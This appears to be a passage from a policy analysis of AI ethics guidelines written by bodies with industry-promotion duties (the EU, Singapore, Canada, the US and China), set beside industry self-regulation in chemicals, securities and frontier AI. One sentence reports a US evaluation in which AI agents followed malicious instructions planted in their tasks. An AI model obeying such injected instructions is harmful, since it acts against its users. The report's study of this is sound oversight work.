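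Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. His slides for a European Parliament event (Metzinger 2019) list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count the lobbying associations with the companies, which brings the total to 26 industry representatives, half of the group. Only four members were ethics specialists, and none was an academic expert on data protection. The software company SAP was linked to the group through an employee, the trade association Digitaleurope, and the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

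The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) reflects the strategy's commercial aims. Its summary starts from the premise that AI's benefits outweigh its risks on the whole. It presents trust as a way to "facilitate AI's uptake" and expresses the hope that ethics will inspire "a unique brand of AI". A person can believe all this and still want strict rules, since a scandal would damage the brand. But a prohibition is certain to reduce uptake somewhat, and the trust it earns is hard to measure.

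### From red lines to critical concerns

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. They held several workshops. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

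A leaked draft of the EU's AI ethics guidelines had a section of red lines listing uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a post by Freshfields, a law firm that took part in some of the EU expert group's workshops. The draft that the group published on 18 December 2018 put such uses under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that members had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. In the final guidelines of April 2019, the concerns appeared as examples in the closing pages.

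The table follows the four uses through both published texts and into the EU's AI Act.

| Proposed red line | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A concern, with support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position | The same | Outside the law, which excludes military uses |
| Scoring citizens | A concern when public authorities do it on a large scale | A concern when public authorities or private companies do it | Banned for both if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
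| Facial recognition | A strong concern unless existing law or core values clearly justify it | A concern, with a call for clear limits | Police may not use it live in public places, with exceptions |
| AI in disguise | A human "always has to know" | People "should always know" | A legal duty to disclose, unless the fact is obvious |

The group weakened the guidelines most between the leaked text and the December draft, when it replaced prohibitions with statements of concern. The public consultation opened after this change, so the people who sent more than 500 comments over the following six weeks were responding to a draft that no longer contained the bans. Canada's seed companies had a similar advantage in biotechnology when they commented on draft guidance before other groups saw it.

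The later change from "has to" to "should" matters less than it seems because the guidelines were voluntary either way, but it does affect how easily someone could turn the sentence into law or a contract term. The section on long-term risks, such as AI that improves itself without supervision or becomes conscious, changed much more. It had its own heading in December, but according to Klöver and Fanta, all that remained in April was a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

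Other edits made the guidelines stricter. The group added private companies to the passage on scoring. It made obeying the law a separate condition of trustworthy AI, after commenters complained that the draft blurred ethics and law. It dropped the slogan "made in Europe", since the guidance should cover any AI used in Europe, wherever a company built it. It also removed "beneficence", the principle that AI should do good, which had given the group a place to describe AI's benefits in the draft.

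One general prohibition did survive. In the passage Smuha quotes, a developer who finds no ethically acceptable compromise between conflicting principles should not proceed with the system "in that form". Metzinger acknowledges this in his own slides. The prohibition is far less specific than a red line, because the developer decides whether an acceptable compromise exists. Two people could easily agree that a product scores citizens but disagree about whether the trade-offs are acceptable.

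### Who removed the red lines

Metzinger blames the industry members, who he says pressed for the term to be removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, and her article is the fullest defence of how it worked. She points out that the group adopted documents by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, including Metzinger. She adds that opinions on the most controversial questions often did not divide by type of employer.

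Smuha's examples of such questions are long-term risks and the principle of beneficence. Klöver and Fanta's reporting supports her on long-term risks. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the group kept the section on them. But Smuha's examples do not include the red lines, so her general point does not answer Metzinger's specific one. Bergmann's part in drafting the red lines does show that company employees were not all on one side.

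Consensus stops a group of companies from adding text that others reject, but it also helps them keep out text they oppose. Suppose each of the 52 members independently had a 97% chance of accepting a ban. All of them would accept it only about 21% of the time (0.97⁵²). The real obstacle was lower, because the rules allowed a vote when consensus failed and members could trade one passage for another. Still, supporters of a ban had to win over nearly everyone, while a company that opposed it needed only to make agreement difficult. The Commission's choice of members and procedure had therefore given industry considerable power to block prohibitions before any lobbying began.

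Both witnesses had interests of their own. Smuha was defending a process she had helped run. Metzinger wanted the debate moved to universities, and in his slides he proposed spending 12.5% of "the investment" on a European ethics hub and a network for education. Minutes showing who asked for each deletion would be stronger evidence than either account. The leaked draft does confirm that the red lines existed and that the group removed them.

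### Whether the guidelines were ethics washing

Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Times Higher Education reported that he warned university leaders that companies hoping to profit from AI had made an "industry" of it. He also applied the charge to the Commission's group, describing ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy" in an opinion piece extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject there, although he was not proud of them.

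His definition depends on motive, which is hard to prove, but it also implies that regulation came later or was weaker than it would otherwise have been, which can be checked. The group did stop discussing laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, but the delay was short. The December draft scheduled the policy recommendations for May 2019, and the group published them on 26 June.

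Those recommendations were meant to promote investment, yet they were firmer than the ethics guidelines and called for the ban that the guidelines had left out. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by an organisation that Dignum co-founded, lists a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals as its first highlight. Smuha adds that the group asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the critical concerns, and to consider compulsory audits and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives.

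A promotion duty may not always soften the text written alongside it. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* complains that the recommendations aimed above all at maximum uptake of AI, yet credits them for calling for a ban on scoring and for criteria for red lines. One explanation is that the recommendations were addressed to governments, while the guidelines asked companies to change their own behaviour immediately. A company gives up little by asking governments not to score their citizens, or by asking the Commission to explore a law that lobbyists can still contest. Fanny Hidvégi, a member of the group who worked for the campaign organisation Access Now, still found the recommendations short of "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms", according to Access Now's *EU should ban AI powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance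 say experts*.

The Commission did not act on its expert group's advice at once. It published a consultation paper in February 2020, and two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned social scoring only by or for public authorities. A civil society statement published by Amnesty International (2021) asked lawmakers to extend the ban to private actors, and the final law did so.

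Article 5 of the Act, as passed in 2024, bans eight practices, including social scoring, live facial recognition by police, harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, and reading employees' or pupils' emotions. The bans have applied since February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act's preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and their seven requirements.

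The guidelines therefore did not replace regulation, and they probably helped to shape it. But more than six years passed between the December draft and the day a ban on companies scoring citizens took effect. A voluntary red line in 2019 would have given customers and journalists something definite to cite in the meantime. The Commission and the legislature were mainly responsible for the delay, and EU laws of this size often take years.

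### Singapore's model frameworks

Singapore's IMDA and the data protection commission within it published the Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. In it, they ask companies to assign internal responsibility for AI, decide how much human control each use needs, manage their data and models, and communicate with the people affected. To decide on human control, a company uses a matrix to rate the probability and severity of harm, then chooses whether a person should approve each decision, supervise and step in, or stay out of it.

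Many of the practices are worded permissively, as things companies "can consider". But the accompanying self-assessment guide, to which more than 60 organisations contributed, turns the principles into questions that an employee could answer. Neither text prohibits any uses, and a company that rates a harm as severe and proceeds anyway only has to explain its decision to its own management.

In 2022 IMDA added AI Verify, a testing framework with software that companies run on their own systems. It covers eleven principles, with technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability and a checklist of processes for the rest. AI Verify sets no pass mark and only tests whether a system does what its developer claims, so a developer can do well by claiming little. A tested claim is still better than an untested one, because a customer can ask for the report and compare it with another company's.

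IMDA revised its guidelines to recommend more precautions as the technology changed, but it added no penalties. The 2024 framework for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, proposes that developers report incidents and submit models to outside testers. A January 2026 framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, advises companies to restrict the data and tools an agent can reach and to require human approval before consequential or irreversible actions.

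IMDA's promotion duty is a plausible but partial explanation for the lack of penalties in its AI guidelines, since the same agency wrote binding safety rules for social media. Singapore had already seen social media cause harm, while much of the harm from AI was still only predicted.

### Canada's commissioner inside the industry ministry

Canada tried to write a law from the beginning. In June 2022 its industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced a bill that included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also ran the national programme to expand the AI industry.

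The Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the same government would write. It covered physical, psychological and economic harm to individuals but not harm to communities, and it exempted federal institutions. Breaches could have brought fines of up to 3% of global revenue, or 5% for the worst offences.

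Under the Canadian bill, the minister could designate a senior official of the department as AI and Data Commissioner to help with enforcement. A commissioner who wanted to order an audit of a Canadian company would have been advising a minister whose department was trying to help that company grow. The minister could delegate powers to the commissioner but could also take them back. In its explanatory paper, the department planned to focus in the early years on education and helping businesses comply voluntarily. New regulators often start this way, so the plan alone does not show a bias towards industry.

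Under criticism in Parliament, Champagne proposed amendments in 2023 that named seven classes of high-impact system, including those used for hiring, health care and policing. The amendments also strengthened the commissioner's role, though the commissioner would still have worked in the department. The wording moved in the opposite direction from the European guidelines, probably because opposition members and outside witnesses could examine the text in public and Champagne needed votes. The bill died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

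In September 2023, while the bill was pending, the department published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. The code was meant to precede the law, but the bill never passed and the code remained. Several dozen organisations eventually signed it, promising to assess risks, test their systems, label AI-generated content and support the development of a "robust, responsible AI ecosystem in Canada". A company can therefore comply in part by advancing the department's promotion goals.

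### The US Center's change of mandate

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can be compared before and after June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it. The Biden administration had founded it in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business.

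Lutnick's announcement told the Center to write voluntary guidelines on the security of AI systems, test companies' models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and assess foreign rivals' models. The Center would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It thus kept its safety testing task and gained an explicit duty to oppose some safety rules. Proposals to split the Center are based on this combination.

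The new government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes narrow the guide's scope, so a company that follows the revised version carefully may never ask whether its system spreads falsehoods. The Commerce Department's promotion duty was the same before and after, so the change in administration is the most likely cause. But the duty gave the new leaders a ready justification, and no statute required them to ask Congress before changing the guidance.

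A promoter may test some products very thoroughly. In an evaluation published in September 2025, the Center found that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The finding is useful to anyone choosing a model. It also served American companies, whose own models face such tests only under voluntary agreements.

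### China's industry ministry and its ethics reviews

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is the lead author of rules that require ethics reviews of AI research and development. It issued a draft for comment with ten other bodies in August 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) and notes that China released the final version, still on a trial basis, in April 2026.

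The draft's opening article lists two aims, regulating ethics and spurring "the healthy development of the AI industry." A chapter on support and promotion comes before the chapters on reviews. It calls for helping small companies, providing training, and promoting AI products that comply with the ethical rules.

Even so, the draft imposes many obligations. Companies, universities and hospitals whose AI work may pose ethical risks must submit it to an ethics committee, with details of their algorithms, data and likely users. The committee must include experts on technology, applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend an ordinary review. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, refuse it or ask for changes. It must normally review an approved project again within a year, and it can suspend the work.

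Under the draft, organisations with the means set up their own committees to check projects, and others hire an outside "service center". The weakness is that members of an organisation's own committee would be judging projects on which their employer's revenue depends, even though the draft tells organisations to ensure that their committees work independently. An applicant who objects to a decision appeals to the committee that made it.

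A second review by government-organised experts is compulsory for only three kinds of project:

- systems joining humans and computers that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- systems able to mobilise public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems in situations that involve safety or health risks

The local authority may hand this second review to a service center as well. The draft does not require this to be a different center from the one that did the first review. Projects can skip the second review if they already need a government registration or licence that takes ethics into account.

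Violators face punishment under the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and other laws, but the measures do not set the size of the penalties. The industry ministry helps decide which projects are on the list and leads the interpretation of the measures.

The Chinese text shows that a ministry with a promotion duty can write "shall" throughout. Its obligations also serve political control, since covering systems that influence public opinion protects the government at least as much as the public. The text leaves independent checking mostly to companies, and the multitask model would predict a shortfall there.

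In May 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued broader guidelines covering AI from development to use. Li reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that they call for human oversight in high-risk settings such as health care and finance, and cover AI agents and humanoid robots. She regards the earlier instruments, including the ethics review measures, as soft law, narrow or fragmented. Regulators in Shanghai, Zhejiang and other provinces have begun a four-month enforcement campaign against unsafe training data, misinformation and harm to children.

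### A code with a statute behind it

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The Act requires their developers to document them and, for the most powerful models, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply to all developers of these models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine offenders up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

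Thirteen independent experts chaired the drafting, and about a thousand organisations and individuals contributed. The chairs wrote the text, so a company could object to a sentence but could not stop the group from adopting it. However, the Commission's AI Office, which organised the process, belongs to the same directorate-general that ran the 2018 expert group and promotes investment in AI.

The resulting code is much more specific than the 2019 guidelines. Developers of the most powerful models must define in advance the levels of risk they will not accept, report serious incidents, and bring in outside evaluators unless a stated exception applies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, a problem that receives little attention in the Act itself.

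Yet the code also narrowed between drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers should address. The third, in March 2025, required them to address only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a list of risks for developers to consider. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process that month in protest at how the draft treated threats to information.

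In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the large model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly had to submit written comments or vote for questions in very large online meetings. The chairs had a reason to meet the developers separately, because the duties apply to the developers and only they know how they test their models. But the meetings gave the companies a chance to rebut objections in private. Independent drafters do not remove this advantage unless they also publish what each side asked for.

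Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the Act's reliance on industry standards and codes, and the discretion it leaves to companies, could weaken its limits on AI agents. A legislature can also delay the statute that gives a code its force. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

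| Instrument | Specific | Covers the risky cases | Independently checked | Backed by a penalty | Tightened after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | Partly: detailed questions, no thresholds | All AI, but no banned uses | No | No | No failure to judge by; the AI Act later went further |
| Singapore's frameworks | Partly: practical steps, no pass mark | Yes, including AI agents | Only if the company chooses | No | Revised for new technology |
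| Canada's bill | Weakly at first, better after amendments | High-impact private systems, not federal bodies | Audits on the minister's order | Yes | Never in force |
| US Center's guidance and tests | Yes for tests, partly for guidance | Mainly national security risks | Yes, by agreement with the company | No | Scope narrowed for political reasons |
| China's draft measures | Procedures yes, ethical criteria weakly | Broad, with extra review for three types | Mostly by in-house committees | Yes, under other laws | Too new |
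| EU Code of Practice | Largely | The most powerful models, for four main risks | Partly, by outside evaluators and the AI Office | Yes, through the AI Act | Too new |

Every instrument backed by a penalty is tied to a statute, including the two from industry ministries with strong promotion duties. Legal authority therefore explains the penalties better than the promotion duty does. Canada and China were both willing to punish companies, but neither made checking fully independent. Canada would have put the checkers under the promoting minister, and China leaves most of them on the companies' payrolls. Checking under the EU Code is somewhat more independent, though AI developers still choose their own evaluators.

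### What promoters do well

The best argument for letting promoters write guidelines is speed. The European expert group finished in nine months and met in person nine times. Canada's voluntary code appeared within weeks of a consultation, while its bill spent two and a half years in Parliament and failed. Smuha concedes that speed has a drawback, since the expert group could not test its list of practical questions before the deadline and the Commission tested it afterwards. A voluntary text can at least be corrected quickly, and the group published a revised list in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

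Promoters can also bring in people who build the technology. The Commission already had an advisory body of academics, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, whose 2018 statement on AI Smuha describes as the expert group's first theoretical input. The expert group, which also had industry members, turned such principles into questions that a developer could use. Even Klöver and Fanta, who criticise the loss of the red lines, call the final guidelines remarkably concrete. Industry members may well have both improved the practical detail and weakened the prohibitions, since engineers know how to record a model's decisions and their employers know which products a ban would stop.

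There is better evidence that the Commission's guidelines influenced other texts than that they changed how organisations behave. In May 2019, forty-two countries adopted principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that used the same idea of trustworthy AI. Several experts had sat on both the Commission's and the OECD's expert groups. By the Commission's count, more than 350 organisations tested its assessment list in the second half of 2019. These organisations volunteered, so they were probably already more careful than average, and nobody measured whether their products changed.

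In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Some participants first received the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, with an instruction to consider it. Their answers did not differ measurably from those of the control group. Answering a survey is different from working for a company that has built a code into its procedures, but the result is a reason not to treat signing a code as evidence of better conduct.

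Companies sign guidelines most often when signing has a legal use. More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed the EU Code of Practice by early August 2025 because it offers them a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both remain subject to the Act, so a company that rejects the code must satisfy the regulator in some other way, whereas a company that ignored the 2019 guidelines had nothing further to do.

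## Whether industry associations check and punish their own members

Few industry associations have codes backed by a statute like the AI Act. The rest have to enforce their rules on companies that fund them and are free to leave.

### Why members are hard to police

When an association expels a firm, it loses that firm's fees and weakens its claim to speak for the industry in politics. Competitors who jointly penalise a rival may also be breaking antitrust law, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, their study of the American chemical industry.

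A code can also protect the companies that most need policing. Once every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones, an effect that King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Careless firms gain most, and after an accident they can cite their membership as evidence that they followed accepted practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also discusses the temptation to relax after joining and the temptation to enjoy the industry's better reputation while others pay for it.

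The same shared reputation gives members a reason to watch one another. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy. The chemical industry was an obvious case. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so Union Carbide's accident hurt well-run firms too.

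How far this discourages bad behaviour depends on the number of firms. Suppose a precaution costs a company $3 million and saves its industry $20 million in expected damage to its reputation, shared equally among its members. In an association of 100 firms, the company's share of the savings is $200,000, so it will skip the precaution unless it faces a penalty of more than $2.8 million. In an association of six, its share is about $3.3 million, so it will take the precaution without any threat. King and Lenox suggest that a very large firm such as DuPont may likewise find it worthwhile to improve the industry's reputation even if smaller firms contribute nothing.

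### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1989, the American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care for its roughly 180 member firms. The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices, which prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. According to King and Lenox, a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

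Each company graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the form, with no outside check required. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox measured the results with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of factories' emissions. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, covering three years before the code and seven after it. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products.

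Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as the smoke screen argument predicts. Members then failed to catch up. After 1990 the rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 10.8 percentage points a year, compared with about 1.7 points for members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while improving more slowly than companies that had never signed the code.

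Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier in this comparison. On a second measure, which ranked firms against their peers, members improved significantly more slowly in the simpler analysis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. They were more confident that the code had not helped than that it had done harm. They also suggested that it might have helped indirectly, if activists turned their attention to the companies outside it.

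Estimates that better account for firms choosing to join are less favourable to the code. They cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and they predict membership from factors that should not themselves affect a plant's emissions, such as whether its owner belonged to the association before the code existed. Plants owned by participating firms raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by other firms. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the effect of membership was equivalent to losing nearly four years of reductions.

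The same approach, applied to the same industry and years, shows that Responsible Care did reduce accidents, by about three per 100 plants a year, or roughly 69%. The difference makes sense if shared reputation motivates members. An explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, whereas slightly higher emissions appear only in a government database that few people read. A code without penalties may therefore work for harms that the public notices, which are not always the worst ones.

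Critics' findings reached the industry. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The association later required outside certification of every member's management system. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with directly helping the self-regulation programme achieve its promise.

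Neither set of pollution results covers the years after certification became compulsory, so they cannot show whether it worked. Certification probably makes it harder for a company to join in name only. But an auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the company has procedures and follows them, and a company that does both can still pollute more than its neighbours.

The American nuclear industry offers a more successful model. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Twice it passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox attribute the institute's success partly to the threat of being reported to the commission. They also note that it had fewer members than the chemical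 association and that those members hardly competed, because the government regulated their business. In an industry with more competition, a firm that reported a rival's failings would be accused of trying to steal its customers.

### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, ran into trouble despite government backing. Brokers set it up in 1939 under a 1938 law. From 1971 it also owned and ran Nasdaq, which by 1996 was the second largest stock market in the United States. The NASD therefore had to compete with the New York Stock Exchange to attract companies while policing the dealers who traded on Nasdaq.

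Dealers called market makers stood ready to buy a share at one price, the bid, and sell it at a slightly higher price, the ask. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. If the best bid for a share was $20 and the best ask was $20¼, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250 to dealers. If one dealer raised the bid to $20⅛, the loss fell to $125. Competition among dealers should have produced many such offers.

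In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that dealers almost never quoted prices ending in ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ or ⅞ for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares, including Apple's. The gap between the best bid and the best ask on those shares was therefore at least 25 cents. Differences in trading activity and other ordinary influences on the gap did not explain the pattern, and Christie and Schultz raised the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding.

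Paul Godek offered an innocent explanation in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*. Brokers often sent their customers' orders to a favoured dealer, who matched the best price anyone was quoting. A dealer who improved the price therefore won few extra orders and made trades less profitable for all dealers, so they didn't need to conspire to keep spreads wide. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes*, studied companies that had moved their shares from Nasdaq to the New York or American exchange. Trading costs dropped at once for shares whose dealers had avoided odd eighths but not for the others. This shows that the wide spreads came from Nasdaq, not the companies, but it does not rule out Godek's account, since Nasdaq also had favoured dealers. Barclay was also a consultant to investors who were suing the dealers.

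The strongest evidence came from dealers' words. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the NASD, obtained thousands of hours of taped telephone calls and published its findings in August 1996. Traders told the SEC that colleagues had trained them to avoid odd eighths on shares when dealers' own bids and asks were at least 75 cents apart. Those who broke the convention received harassing calls, and some rivals refused to trade with them. Before May 1994, dealers followed the convention in more than 80% of domestic shares on Nasdaq's main list. But on Instinet, a private system whose prices the public could not see, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally.

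The Instinet figures are compatible with Godek's theory, because a better price on Instinet did not reduce what dealers earned from the public. But if dealers had no reason to offer better prices, nobody would have needed to telephone those who did. The Justice Department found no express agreement among all the dealers, so this was probably a custom that some of them enforced rather than a conspiracy.

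### What the NASD knew

The NASD learned of the convention well before the economists did. At a June 1990 meeting, members of its Trading Committee described it as an "ethic" and said that anyone who narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices could expect telephone calls. The committee decided to leave the matter to a trade association of dealers. In June 1992 a senior executive wrote a memo to NASD leaders that described the absence of odd-eighth quotes and the pressure on dealers, and recommended protecting those who offered better prices. The SEC found that the NASD did not investigate.

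After the Christie and Schultz findings became news in May 1994, the NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the findings. One agreement with an outside economist had allowed it to block publication of the results for $1,000.

The association's duty to promote Nasdaq explains only some of this. In 1990 the NASD worried about wide price gaps because the New York Stock Exchange was using them to lure companies away. A promoter interested only in Nasdaq's growth would have wanted narrower gaps, and the NASD did urge dealers to narrow them. But it didn't investigate, which would have meant punishing the firms that ran its committees. The promotion duty probably did more harm in 1994, when admitting the problem would have damaged Nasdaq's image.

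Market makers held a majority of seats on many of the committees that made trading rules, and the NASD's staff needed permission from committees of members to bring a disciplinary case. Enforcement matched the market makers' interests. Dealers disliked small brokers who used an automatic system for executing small orders, and the NASD investigated those brokers intensively. It was much less strict with dealers who refused to trade at their own quoted prices. In 1994 customers' brokers filed several thousand complaints about such refusals, but the committee that reviewed them dismissed most. The NASD brought two formal cases against the larger firms for this offence in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994. In 1995, with the federal investigation under way, it brought 13.

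Nasdaq traders also reported sales late, which hid market movements from everyone else. During most of 1994, at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades were reported late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. The New York exchange also regulated its own members, so self-regulation alone does not explain the difference.

### Splitting the market from the regulator

In November 1994 the board of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) appointed a committee under former senator Warren Rudman to review how the organisation ran itself. The board kept the matters that federal officials were investigating out of the review. Rudman's committee reported in September 1995 that the NASD had blurred the line between regulating brokers and overseeing Nasdaq, and that its Trading Committee mainly represented market makers. Rudman's committee recommended separate subsidiaries for the two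 jobs, with members of the public filling at least half of each board.

The NASD largely accepted this. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (April 1996) covers the transfer of duties to NASD Regulation, which policed brokers, and to the Nasdaq Stock Market, which ran the exchange. When the SEC censured the NASD that August, it also required professional hearing officers for disciplinary cases, a full record of every order, and more public representation. The NASD committed $100 million over five years to improve surveillance and enforcement.

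Some of the improvement came before the split. Dealers began using odd eighths more after the bad publicity of May 1994, and by July 1995 the share of higher-priced Nasdaq stocks with narrow quotes had risen from about 12% to 22%. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found signs that dealers were still quoting anticompetitively after the reforms, because they offered investors better prices, in finer price steps, more often when they could post quotes anonymously. The commission's 1996 rules had made these anonymous quotes visible to the public, which may have helped investors more than any change to the NASD's boards.

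### FINRA's record

Between 2000 and 2006 the NASD sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers. The merged body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), does not run a stock market. Almost every American broker that deals with the public must belong to it by law, so expulsion closes the business, and the remaining members cannot move to another association.

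FINRA has barred thousands of people from the industry, and in 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and for system failures, its largest penalty at the time. It also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which allows researchers to check its work. About 7% of the advisers in its database between 2005 and 2015 had a record of misconduct, and those with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. These figures suggest that FINRA and employers let too many offenders keep working in the industry.

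FINRA has also missed serious fraud. In 2009 a committee of its board examined why FINRA had not stopped Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates through a member firm. Staff had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The regulatory arm was already separate from Nasdaq by then, so a promotion duty cannot explain the failure. FINRA responded by creating an office to detect fraud.

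In November 2024 a federal appeals court limited FINRA's strongest penalty, ruling that it could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a member before the government had reviewed the decision. A private body that can close companies needs a public body to check its decisions, which slows punishment.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the main industry association for frontier AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members' fees fund it, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its tasks are to identify good safety practices, advance the science of safety, and share information.

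None of these is a promotion duty, and the Forum says it does not lobby. But its 2023 launch text, as copied on Longterm Wiki, also included support for applying AI to problems such as climate change and early cancer detection, an aim the Forum has since dropped. It still comments on government proposals and testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026, neither of which counts as lobbying under US law. The weaker form of conflict remains because the companies that fund and run the Forum sell the technology whose risks it assesses.

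Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each member company. At least four have jobs in policy, global affairs or public affairs, which suit talking to governments better than judging members' engineering. Fortune (2023) reported at the launch that the founders would set up an advisory board within months. In 2024 the Forum still promised one on its website, made up of leaders from across the field, but the site's current description of the Forum's governance doesn't mention one.

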